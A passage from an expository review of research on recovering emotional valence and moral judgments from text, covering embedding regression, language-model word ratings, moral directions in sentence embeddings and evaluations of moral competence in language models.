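| Dong and colleagues, adults | 30 adjectives | 2 | An English word offered as its meaning | 1.1 |
| Dong and colleagues, children | 15 adjectives | 2 | An English word offered with the passage in view | 4.0 |

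The differences were largest in the experiments where the passage was about the quality the word described, but those experiments also used a different measure. Nobody has yet varied one factor at a time, for example by giving the same readers "plarous" as an adjective for a cruel remark and as a noun for a cruel person's spade.

### Transfer and creation of affect

Every reader in these experiments already had feelings about murderers, gardens, quarrels and families. The passage about the body lowered the rating of "plurk" because "murderers" was already an unpleasant word, and the researchers chose it for that reason. Through reading, a new word acquired valence from familiar ones. None of these results shows that reading could produce valence in someone who had none to begin with.

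Most people learn even the word "murderer" from language, since few have met one, so valence can travel through a long chain of words. But the chain has to start somewhere. Turney and Littman started theirs by labelling the word "good" as positive for a computer. People may start from pain, hunger and comfort, long before they can read, and experiments on people aged 7 and over cannot test this.

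Even so, a reader could learn a lot through transfer. Someone who has never entered a temple may have felt awe at a night sky and anger at a vandalised grave, and a good book could attach those feelings to "sacred". "Suffering" is harder to learn this way, because it names some of the feelings that make other words unpleasant. A reader who had never suffered in any way would have much less to transfer.

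It is also unclear whether a feeling passes from word to word. Snefjella and colleagues describe two ways their effect could arise. A reader might feel slightly uneasy while reading about the murderers and store that unease with "plurk". Or she might know, from long experience of language, that bad words tend to occur near other bad words, and conclude that "plurk" is probably a bit bad. Both would lower her rating of the word. The researchers suggest that measuring heart rate or sweating during reading could help distinguish the two, but they did not do this. The second route requires no feelings during the experiment, only knowledge of which words are pleasant, so a computer program with that knowledge could take it too.

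## Predicting emotional ratings of words from text

A program can use text and human ratings of some words to predict how people would rate other words. The usual method needs an embedding for every word and human ratings for a few thousand of them. Many studies take the ratings from the Warriner norms of 2013, which give average valence, arousal and dominance for 13,915 English words on scales from 1 to 9. "Pedophile" and "rapist" have a valence of about 1.3, and "happiness" and "vacation" about 8.5.

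### Fitting a valence direction

The program looks for the weighted sum of a word's embedding numbers that best predicts its rating, a procedure called linear regression:

$$\hat{y}=\alpha+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the numbers in the word's embedding and $\hat{y}$ is its predicted rating. The program sets the constant $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta$ to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings over all the rated words. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, called the valence direction. A word's predicted rating depends only on its projection, which is how far it lies along that direction.

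Take some invented embeddings with three numbers each:

| Word | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| bad | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| kind | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| cruel | 1 | 4 | −1 | held back |

Suppose regression on the first three words and many others gives $\alpha=5$ and weights of 0, 0 and 3. The valence direction then runs along the third number. "Cruel" has −1 as its third number, which puts it towards the unpleasant end, so its predicted rating is 5 + 3 × (−1) = 2.

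The program never used a rating for "cruel". Researchers test a valence direction the same way. They fit the weights to some of the rated words, then compare the predictions for the remaining words with people's ratings.

### The antonym problem

The example also shows why a program can't simply give each word its nearest neighbour's rating. The cosine between "cruel" and "kind" is 16/18, or 0.89, but between "cruel" and "bad" it is only 9/18, or 0.50, because "kind" and "cruel", like "good" and "bad", fit many of the same gaps in sentences. The program would therefore give "cruel" the same rating as "kind", an 8. The regression avoids this mistake by putting no weight on the first two numbers, which reflect what people use the words to talk about. In real embeddings no single number represents valence, so the regression has to find a combination of numbers that predicts it.

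Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024) recount in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* that early attempts to predict a word's ratings by averaging those of closely related words worked poorly. Later researchers applied regression to word2vec embeddings, which a small neural network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. Their predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.8, and the method also worked for words left out of the fitting.

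A word's neighbours are still useful for predicting its rating. Martínez and colleagues compared several published sets of estimates, including one based on each word's similarity to words that people had already rated. That set correlated with the Warriner valence ratings at 0.80, not far below the 0.84 for regression, so most of a word's neighbours evidently share its value. Opposites cause trouble for particular words, but moral vocabulary has many of them, such as kind and cruel, just and unjust, and sacred and profane.

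### Valence and arousal in GloVe and word2vec

In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) fitted directions for all three of the Warriner ratings. He used GloVe embeddings, which are computed from how often words occur near one another, in this case on web pages. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. He measured these correlations on the same words he used to find the directions. But he used nearly 14,000 words and compressed each embedding to at most 80 numbers, so the regression had little scope to memorise individual ratings and would probably do almost as well on new words.

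The pleasant end of the valence direction includes "wonderful", "exquisite" and "celebrate", and the unpleasant end includes "violent", "heinous", "shameful" and "vile". Many of the words at the unpleasant end express moral condemnation, although the raters had judged only how pleasant words were. The word "caused" appears at the low end of the dominance direction, among words for harm and disease, which fits Hauser and Schwarz's finding that "cause" tends to appear with words for bad things.

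Plisiecki also used 58,009 Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion to find a direction for each of 27 emotions, and measured how closely each one lined up with the valence direction on a scale from −1 to 1. Love scored 0.59 and annoyance −0.51, as one would expect, but caring scored 0.04 and relief 0.00. The figure for relief is unreliable because its direction fitted the comments poorly. The figure for caring makes sense, since the words nearest to its direction include both "compassionate" and "hospice". People express care mostly when something is wrong, so a single valence score mixes the goodness of the response with the badness of what prompted it.

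Cheng (2021), in *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity*, used a different method and got a different result for arousal. Cheng measured the similarity of every pair of 468 words in word2vec, used a program to arrange the words on a two-dimensional map with similar words close together, and only then compared the map with people's ratings. Position along one axis matched valence almost perfectly, in Cheng's description, while arousal seemed to be absent. When a second program sorted the words into clusters, valence again explained the grouping best, followed by how concrete and how common the words were. Cheng calls these analyses exploratory.

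A regression can predict arousal from one set of embeddings at 0.58 even when arousal doesn't show up in the similarities between words in another set. The similarity between two words depends on all their numbers at once, so a quality shows up in it only if it makes a large difference to those numbers, while a regression can detect a quality that makes a very small one.

Suppose the invented embeddings had a fourth number, 0.1 for exciting words and −0.1 for calm ones. It would change any cosine by about 0.001 at most, too little to notice when looking at similarities. But a regression could give it a weight of 20 and, with a constant of 5, predict arousal ratings of 7 for the exciting words and 3 for the calm ones. Plisiecki's results fit this explanation. He kept the 18 largest components of the embeddings for valence and 80 for arousal, although he chose these numbers to make the directions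 stable and easy to interpret, not just to improve the fit.

People also agree less about arousal. Two large sets of human ratings correlate at 0.92 for valence but only 0.61 for arousal, according to Martínez and colleagues. Plisiecki's 0.58 is therefore nearly as close to the Warriner arousal ratings as another group of people came. (Directions inside a language model show a larger imbalance, 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which suggests that how exciting a word is depends on a situation that the isolated word doesn't supply.)

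### Whether the human ratings supply the answer

The results on held-out words are the best reply to the objection that these programs learn valence from the ratings and not from the text. If text contained no information about valence, ratings of "good", "bad" and "kind" would not help predict the rating of "cruel". The embeddings placed "cruel" on the same side as "bad" before anyone supplied a rating, and the ratings were needed only to identify which differences between words correspond to valence.

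Programs don't need to be trained on ratings of individual words either. *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses* (2019) describes a test in which programs trained on about ten thousand sentences that people had rated for emotion, then predicted the Warriner ratings of single words. A neural network that started from embeddings did far better than three simpler methods. The programs still needed people to rate whole sentences, however, so the test doesn't answer the objection that they depend on human ratings.

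A stricter test is to look for valence in the embeddings without using any ratings until the end, as Cheng did. But Cheng's words came from an earlier experiment designed to include equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant words. This mix probably made valence stand out more than it does in ordinary vocabulary.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Representing affect information in word embeddings*, found much less when they took 5,586 words from a broader list. They computed the two directions along which the words' GloVe embeddings varied most, and these correlated with valence at only 0.12 and −0.01. Among 80 emotion words, similarity in GloVe correlated at 0.27 with similarity in people's ratings. Yet when Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to human ratings, it put 75% of the held-back words on the correct side of the midpoint for valence. The information was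 in the embeddings, but it was not among the most conspicuous differences between words. (The two main directions accounted for only about 7% of the variation, so there was plenty of room for it elsewhere.)

A learner with only these embeddings might therefore have the information about valence but be unable to isolate it. Even if it found the right direction, it would still need information about which end was good, as Turney and Littman's program did.

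### Asking language models for ratings

Researchers can ask a language model to rate words, so they don't need to fit a direction. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked for such ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They compared the answers with two sets of human norms. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words on qualities including valence, arousal and concreteness. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word names through each of six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The team used all the Glasgow words to compare valence ratings, and the 4,442 words that appear in both sets to compare ratings of senses and actions.

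The models received almost the same instructions as the human raters. But when asked about sensations and actions, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the team changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". For consistency, the team changed the Glasgow questions in the same way. For example, the models rated how arousing "human beings think each word is".

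GPT-3.5's valence ratings of words correlated at 0.90 with the human ratings in the Glasgow norms and at 0.83 with those in another set of norms. The two sets of human ratings correlated with each other at 0.93, so GPT-3.5 came close to human agreement on the Glasgow norms and somewhat less close on the other set.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as another person does. They expressed the difference as Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. In the table, a positive *d* means the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, and a negative *d* means it agreed with them more. Interoceptive ratings measure how much people experience something through sensations inside the body.

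| Model | Images in pre-training | Valence correlation, Glasgow | Valence correlation, other norms | *d* for valence | *d* for interoceptive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.61 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.88 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| PaLM | No | 0.78 | 0.44 | −0.17 | 3.46 |
| Gemini | Yes | 0.87 | 0.83 | −0.49 | 4.06 |

All four models matched a person's valence ratings better than another person did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model's rating is probably close to the average of many people's ratings. Such an average usually predicts one person's ratings better than another person's ratings do, since those reflect individual quirks.

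The team thinks its results largely don't depend on which norms are used, apart from Gemini's arousal ratings. But PaLM's valence correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on the second set of norms, and its two sets of ratings correlated with each other at only 0.42. PaLM was evidently an unreliable rater, so the strong result for valence doesn't hold for every language model of that period.

### Valence and felt bodily states

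The models did much worse on interoceptive ratings. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell well below human agreement, and only GPT-4 came close. The human benchmark is less reliable here than for valence, because only 105 pairs of people had rated enough of the same words, compared with 22,730 pairs for the Glasgow ratings. But the small number of pairs can't explain gaps of two to four standard deviations.

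The gap matters for "suffering". People find fraud, famine and nausea all unpleasant, but only nausea is a bodily sensation. A learner that knew the valence of all three words could say that they name bad things. If it couldn't also tell which of them people feel, it would have trouble separating suffering from other bad things, and it would not know to ask whether a lobster in boiling water feels anything.

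GPT-4's result is evidence that a learner doesn't need a body to answer such questions correctly, since GPT-4, like GPT-3.5, had none. Training on images doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, because Gemini was also trained on images and did worst. GPT-4 may have been better at using what people write about their sensations, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about how it trained the two models for anyone to be sure.

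These models are also old. Xu and colleagues collected the ratings from OpenAI's models in May and June 2023 and used the first version of Gemini Pro. A later model, DeepSeek-V3, did about as well as GPT-4 in a further check. But newer models aren't always better at this task. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and newer than GPT-4. Across the eleven senses and types of action, the correlations between its ratings and people's ranged from −0.08 to 0.51.

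### Properties that models list unprompted

A rating question specifies which quality the model should consider. Psychologists can also give people a word and ask what comes to mind, without mentioning emotion or sensation. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave this task to 21 language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

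In the first experiment, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and action, internal states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. Asked about "justice", for example, someone might think of a judge's robes, her own anger at being cheated, or just the word "law". For every noun, the researchers compared how often the models and the people gave each kind of answer.

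The models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer answers about internal states and emotion. Averaged over the four categories, the best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, including many emotion words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

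Chlapanis and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers, but sorting some of them by hand made almost no difference. In the first experiment, they also compared answers about English words with a study of German words, which may have widened the gap. The gap was nearly as large in the second experiment, for which they report no translation.

The human ceiling may be slightly too demanding, because it compares one group of people with another. Each model answered ten times, which is more like questioning one person repeatedly, and one person's associations would presumably match a group's less well than another group's would. But the models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled people's, so pooling several models would probably not have been enough to reach the human ceiling.

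The models did far better when the researchers asked them about particular qualities. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including emotion, morality and how good or bad the thing is. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better on this task. The models therefore have a good deal of information about which words people connect with feelings, but they seldom mention feelings unless asked. This may be partly because developers train chat models to explain things, so a model given the word "justice" tends to produce something like a dictionary entry.

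*How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) compared human and model ratings of 695 words that children learn early. The two agreed well on concreteness but poorly on arousal and on iconicity, which is how far a word's sound resembles its meaning. *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*, from Asia Research News, reports that some models' ratings also exaggerated relations found in the human data, such as children's tendency to learn concrete words sooner than abstract ones. A model might do this because it rates words partly by what is typical of their kind. If so, it could rate the average word accurately but miss what is distinctive about a word like "sacred".

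### Other explanations for the agreement

The Glasgow and Warriner norms predate these models, so a model may have seen the ratings it was later asked to produce. A model that simply copied one set of ratings would match that set noticeably better than others. Martínez and colleagues include estimates from a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had trained on the Warriner ratings, and these correlated at 0.97 with the Warriner valence ratings but at only 0.91 and 0.86 with two other sets of human ratings. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without that training, correlated at 0.90 with the Warriner ratings, 0.93 with the Glasgow ratings and 0.87 with the third set. It did not match the Warriner ratings best, and it matched none of the three sets much better than they match one another. Its ratings look more like those of another group of people than like a copy, although it could still have absorbed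 some of the published numbers.

Martínez and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the valence of more than 60,000 phrases for which there was no large set of human ratings to copy. It rated "I love you", "pure joy" and "on cloud nine" among the most positive, and "ethnic cleansing" and "child abuse" among the most negative. These ratings are sensible, but nobody can calculate how accurate the whole list is without human ratings to compare it with.

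A few leaked ratings might also improve a model's ratings of other words. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and action ratings of English words, its correlations on the test words rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven senses and types of action. Training on Dutch ratings helped with English words too. However, training with question-and-answer exercises on sensory ratings helped much less and did not improve the interoceptive ratings. A model that merely came across a table of norms among billions of web pages might therefore gain little from it.

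Human feedback is harder to rule out. Xu and colleagues argue that it can't have changed their results much, because developers penalise a model for moving too far from its pre-trained version when training it on feedback. This argument is more convincing for smell or touch than for valence, since the feedback consists of approval and disapproval. But regression on word2vec reached about 0.8 without any feedback, so most of the agreement on valence doesn't depend on it. Feedback may account for some of the difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

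Training on images can't explain the agreement, because OpenAI pre-trained GPT-3.5 on text alone and it reached 0.90.

The wording of the prompts affects what the correlations mean, though it doesn't cast doubt on them. Xu and colleagues asked how human beings regard each word, and Martínez and colleagues asked how reading it "makes a person feel". Both questions are about other people's attitudes. An anthropologist could answer them correctly about a community whose values she found baffling, and a language model could answer them whether or not anything mattered to it. Asking "How does this word make you feel?" would not show whether anything matters to the model, because a model trained on what people write would probably answer as people do.

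## Moral judgments recovered from text

Predicting the valence of words from text, as word2vec and GPT-3.5 can, is not enough to predict moral judgments. Surgery is unpleasant but usually permissible, and a fraud that makes someone rich and is never discovered is wrong even though it may be pleasant for everyone who knows about it. A learner that had only the valence of words would misjudge both.

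In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues estimated how far valence and morality overlap for 20,788 words and phrases in American texts. They scored each word for moral relevance (how strongly people connect it with morality) and moral polarity (how good or bad those connections are). The sentiment of the sentences around a word correlated with its moral polarity at 0.45 but with its moral relevance at only −0.14. Sentiment therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in polarity and almost none of the variation in relevance. Desserts, for example, are very pleasant but morally neutral. The true overlap may be somewhat larger, because the sentiment of the surrounding sentences is an imperfect measure of a word's valence.

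### The moral direction

The best-known method for finding right and wrong in a language model treats morality as a direction in an embedding space. Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues began this work in 2019, and Schramowski and colleagues developed it further in 2022. As Ramezani and Xu describe it in *Moral association graph* (2024), the method uses the language model BERT to turn actions with an obvious moral character, such as killing and helping, into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a whole sentence. These embeddings are used to construct a direction that separates right from wrong, much like the good-minus-bad direction in a word embedding. A new phrase's score is its similarity to that direction. A score near 1 or −1 means that the phrase has a strong moral character, and a score near 0 means that it is neutral.

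Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, stress that this direction, which runs from "do" to "don't", was present in the embeddings before anyone retrained the model on moral material. The researchers still supplied some human judgment by choosing the actions, which play a role similar to that of Turney and Littman's seed words.

Ramezani and Xu tested a multilingual version on texts that people had marked as moral or non-moral. Its scores correlated with the human labels at 0.33 for Reddit posts, 0.14 for tweets and 0.07 for short rules of conduct. These low figures are not a fair measure of the method, because it was designed to tell right from wrong and the labels recorded only whether a text concerned morality. Ramezani and Xu also scored each word separately and averaged the results, which lost the advantage of embedding whole sentences.

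Averaging causes another problem in judging whether an act is right, because "you should help him" and "you should not help him" consist of almost the same words. An embedding of the whole sentence can register the "not", but the method doesn't guarantee that the score will then change sign. Pleasant wording can also distort the score, as in "give your grandmother a lovely warm cup of poison", where nearly every word is associated with kindness.

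### Separating the moral foundations

A single direction from right to wrong can't distinguish a cruel act from a sacrilegious one if both are equally wrong. In *The Meanings of Morality*, Hoover, Horton and Dehghani looked for finer distinctions by running factor analyses on the embeddings of moral terms. Osgood's team used the same procedure on people's ratings, but here terms form a factor when their embeddings vary together. Hoover and colleagues first tested whether the factors matched the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory, then repeated the analysis with terms that people had volunteered when asked about morality. The factors only partly matched the theory. Because psychologists devised the foundations to explain people's judgments rather than their word use, the mismatch could be due to a shortcoming of the embeddings or of the theory.

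Park and colleagues looked for the moral foundations in embeddings of whole tweets. They used 35,108 tweets on subjects such as the 2016 presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. People had labelled each tweet either as non-moral or with any of ten moral elements, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. The researchers then trained two versions of the same sentence-embedding model.

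The unsupervised version did not use the labels. In training, it pulled each tweet towards a slightly altered copy of itself and pushed it away from another tweet chosen at random. The supervised version used the labels to decide which tweets belonged together. For example, it pulled a tweet labelled "harm" and "betrayal" towards another with the same two labels. It pushed that tweet away from either a tweet labelled with the opposite virtues, care and loyalty, or a tweet about other foundations, such as cheating or purity.

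When Park and colleagues plotted the results on a plane, the unsupervised version showed no discernible clusters. The supervised version showed a cluster for each virtue and vice, with the virtues in one half of the plot and the vices in the other. On a scale where 100 means identical, care tweets had an average similarity of 81 to one another, 28 to harm tweets and 5 to cheating tweets. These figures come from the tweets used in training, so they partly measure how well the model fitted its labels. But the training did not build in some of the pattern, such as the similarity of 50 between care and purity tweets.

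Park and colleagues conclude that self-supervision alone is not enough to capture the complexity of morality. Their result supports a narrower conclusion. Nothing in the unsupervised training rewarded the model for grouping tweets by moral foundation, and tweets about a hurricane probably resemble one another more than they resemble tweets about an election, whatever moral concern they express. Moral information may be present without being conspicuous, as Zhang and colleagues found for valence in GloVe embeddings. (Researchers have since looked for the foundations as directions in the activations of larger language models.)

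### Moral labels without human answers

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) obtained moral verdicts from four pretrained models without giving them any correct answers. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B, and none had received human feedback or other training after pretraining. The models marked each claim true or false. One claim was that somebody who fed a neighbour's dog expired meat had clearly done wrong.

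Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels that the model finds most coherent. A search program starts by labelling a few items at random. It then proposes labels for other items, and revises earlier ones, to increase a score that has roughly this form:

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other items with their labels})\;-\;\text{penalty for contradictions}$$

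Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its provisional label, and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to that label after processing the other labeled items. The penalty rules out pairs such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The program usually accepts only changes that raise the score, but it sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

If the labels on four items all fit together, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9. The log probabilities then sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. Reversing one label might lower its probability to 0.1, and the odd example might lower the other three to 0.7. The sum would fall to about −3.4, so the program would normally reject the change, even though nobody has told it which label is right.

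The resulting labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. The chat versions of the same models, which had received further training, agreed less often. On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by type of moral theory, the method raised Mistral's accuracy on commonsense morality from 67% to 96%, and the smaller Llama's from 65% to 86%. On duties and justice, the smaller Llama's accuracy rose from about 58% to 80%.

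The weakest results were on the utilitarian items, where Mistral reached 60% and the larger Llama 82%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their example item requires little weighing. The model must choose the more pleasant of two afternoons of hide and seek, one in which a little brother giggles and one in which he gets tired enough to nap. The models were worst at something close to valence and best at everyday right and wrong. This is some evidence that they did not judge right and wrong by pleasantness alone, although comparing two similar scenes may simply be a harder task.

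Alizadeh and colleagues mean something different by supervision than Park and colleagues do, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. For Park and colleagues, supervision is any information about which moral category a tweet belongs to, and their unsupervised model received no hint that the subject was morality. Alizadeh and colleagues withheld the answers, but their prompts asked the questions in English and included the words "clearly wrong" and "True", which the models had already processed in an enormous number of sentences. Turney and Littman supplied the same kind of information by hand when they specified which group of seeds was the good one. The Alizadeh and Park studies also used models of very different sizes, and sorting tweets into ten categories is harder than choosing between two answers.

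The later study is more informative about learning from text alone, because a person reading about morality also has access to the words "right" and "wrong". However, it used human labels to measure success. The people who wrote and labelled the ETHICS scenarios were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the benchmark's creators discarded scenarios on which the labellers disagreed, so high accuracy means agreement on fairly easy cases. Some of the longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. A model trained on web pages may have processed the same posts along with the verdicts, in which case it could answer from memory.

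### Moral associations that people seldom write down

People might have moral reactions that they rarely express in writing, perhaps because everyone shares them. Ramezani and Xu's study bears on this possibility because it compares models trained on text with data from a word-association game. In the game, people see a cue such as "cigarette" and reply with the first words that come to mind. The moral score of a cue is the share of replies that appear in a dictionary of 1,705 moral words:

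$$\mathrm{score}(c)=\frac{\text{replies to } c \text{ that are moral words}}{\text{all replies to } c}$$

If 8 of 100 replies to "cigarette" were words like "bad" or "disgusting", the word's score would be 0.08. Calculating these scores requires no training. If people have important moral associations that they don't write down, these scores should predict moral judgments better than text-trained models do.

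The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and whether people had labelled a text as moral. The word2vec method measures how close a word is to clusters of words from a moral dictionary. The emotion version of the association score counts replies that are emotion words.

| Texts | Associations, moral words | Associations, emotion words | Word2vec | Moral direction | GPT-4 |
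|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.475 | 0.256 | 0.522 | 0.329 | 0.375 |
| Tweets | 0.276 | 0.105 | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.209 |
| Rules of conduct | 0.244 | 0.067 | 0.237 | 0.066 | 0.187 |

Word2vec did about as well as the association scores, so these results give little evidence of unwritten moral associations. They also show that emotion words are a poor substitute for moral ones. GPT-4's lower scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4 is far more capable than word2vec, so its scores probably reflect the procedure of rating words one at a time more than what it had learned from text.

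The association scores had a clearer advantage on a list of words rated for each moral foundation. For loyalty, their correlation with the ratings was 0.21, compared with −0.12 for word2vec and 0.11 for GPT-3.5. For authority, it was 0.30, compared with 0.19 for word2vec and 0.12 for GPT-3.5. The three methods were almost equal for care, at 0.29, 0.28 and 0.28, perhaps because people write about harm more explicitly than about loyalty. But all the correlations are low. The list also came from news articles that people had annotated, so it is not a good test of what people leave unwritten.

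"Cigarette" is a more suggestive case. The words that Ramezani and Xu's method extracted from the game included "dirty", "stink", "evil" and "killer". GPT-4, asked why some people consider cigarettes a moral issue, listed things like "secondhand smoke", "addiction" and "responsibility". Psychologists have found that disgust as well as concern about health leads people to moralise smoking, and the disgust is easier to see in the players' replies. This is a difference between tasks as much as between learners, since a request for reasons invites respectable reasons. (The nearest neighbours of "cigarette" in word2vec were mostly brands and other words for cigarettes, such as "ciggies".)

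### Whose morality a learner recovers

Text from one community may teach a learner that community's morality and little about anyone else's. Ramezani and Xu tested their methods against answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about issues such as abortion. They compared English word associations with answers from the United States, Dutch ones with answers from the Netherlands, and Spanish ones with answers from Argentina and Uruguay. The association scores did better than every text-based method except GPT-4. The text-based methods did worse in Dutch and Spanish than in English, which suggests that they represent the morality of English speakers best. The association scores also did worst for Argentina and Uruguay, possibly because the researchers translated the moral dictionary into Spanish with Google Translate.

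This comparison doesn't show that any method recovered a country's moral verdicts. Ramezani and Xu used the absolute values of the survey answers, so 0 meant a non-moral issue and 1 a highly moral one. A country that firmly accepts abortion and a country that firmly condemns it would get the same score.

Ramezani and colleagues' historical reconstruction does estimate verdicts as well as relevance, and it covers American English from the 1850s to the 2000s. They first calculated both scores from modern word associations. If a word has $T$ replies, of which $M$ are moral, $P$ morally positive and $N$ morally negative, then

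$$\text{relevance}=\frac{M}{T},\qquad \text{polarity}=\frac{P-N}{2T}+\frac{1}{2}$$

If "smoking" drew 100 replies, of which 4 were positive moral words and 16 were negative ones, its relevance would be 0.20 and its polarity 0.44, slightly on the bad side of 0.5. The team then trained a neural network to predict these scores from the contexts of words in recent texts, and applied it to texts from earlier decades, for which nobody can collect word associations.

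The predictions for modern words held back from training correlated with the association scores at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity. The network also rated diseases as more morally relevant than other words of similar valence, so its relevance ratings reflected more than unpleasantness. In the historical texts, the relevance of "Axis" rose sharply in the 1940s. Supernatural beings, including gods, devils and ghosts, lost moral relevance over the whole period. A learner with only nineteenth-century American books would therefore form a different idea of the moral relevance of gods from one with only recent newspapers, and could not tell that it had changed.

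The early estimates could be biased toward present-day morality, because the method assumes that contexts which signal moral concern today also signalled it in 1850, and its word embeddings come from BERT, which was trained on modern text. Ramezani and colleagues also acknowledge that editorial policy and genre affect what survives in print, and that text omits tone and gesture.

Text records both how people treat one another and how they think they should. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with 8,094 statements that each paired a human right with one of 213 social groups. The pretrained models failed to affirm the right in about 12% of cases, compared with 4% after the coherence search. All the models affirmed rights more often when the statement said that poor people, for example, "should have" a right than when it said they "have" it. The researchers count every denial as bias, but denying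 that a group has a right can accurately describe an unjust society. The improvement with "should" suggests that the models had learned the difference between how people are treated and how they should be treated.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Scores for single words, factors among moral terms and clusters of tweets are evidence about association. The scenarios in ETHICS require a model to judge a described act, so they can test whether it can apply moral concepts, but only if its training data didn't include the same case or a very similar one.

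A learner can give the right verdict for a bad reason, even on a new case. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They call one obstacle to testing competence the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

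Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and a co-author of the roadmap, describes the proposed tests in an interview with the university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026). The questions should be new, because models have already processed the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. Testers should also vary each question in ways that matter morally and ways that don't. For example, a competent model should judge that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but not when planning a surprise party, and its verdict shouldn't depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The wording and format should vary too, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The roadmap also calls for separate evaluations for different cultures. May doesn't think current systems are morally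 competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

This is a much better test of application than accuracy on fixed scenarios, and most research has not used anything like it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that evaluations put too much weight on whether the verdict is correct. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested whether models can identify and weigh the morally relevant features of a case. The models did better than non-experts on standard vignettes, but several did worse than people when the relevant details were mixed with irrelevant ones. One would expect this if the models relied partly on the vignette writers having already selected the relevant details. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports a similar weakness in older models, whose apparent moral preferences changed when researchers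 slightly altered the labels in the prompt.

Newer models are better at identifying morally relevant considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that the most capable models mention 83 to 89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people. Such a high figure would be hard to explain by word association alone.

A model can mention a consideration without basing its verdict on it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the explanations and choices of 13 models. Nearly all the explanations used language that psychologists associate with the most mature stages of moral development, but some models chose actions that didn't match their stated justifications. The study suggests that the models acquired this language through training on human feedback, but its evidence is only correlational. To find out whether a consideration affects a verdict, researchers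 have to change the consideration and see whether the verdict changes. They can rewrite the case or alter the numbers inside the model that represent the consideration.

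## Emotion and moral concepts inside language models

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model's next word depends on these activations. Researchers use two methods to study which concepts the activations represent. In probing, they look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes texts involving a concept from texts that don't. In steering, they change the activations and observe what the model then writes or chooses.

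### Probing and steering

Both methods usually start by finding a direction for the concept. The simplest way is to collect some texts that involve the concept and some that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

$$v=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}h_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}h_j$$

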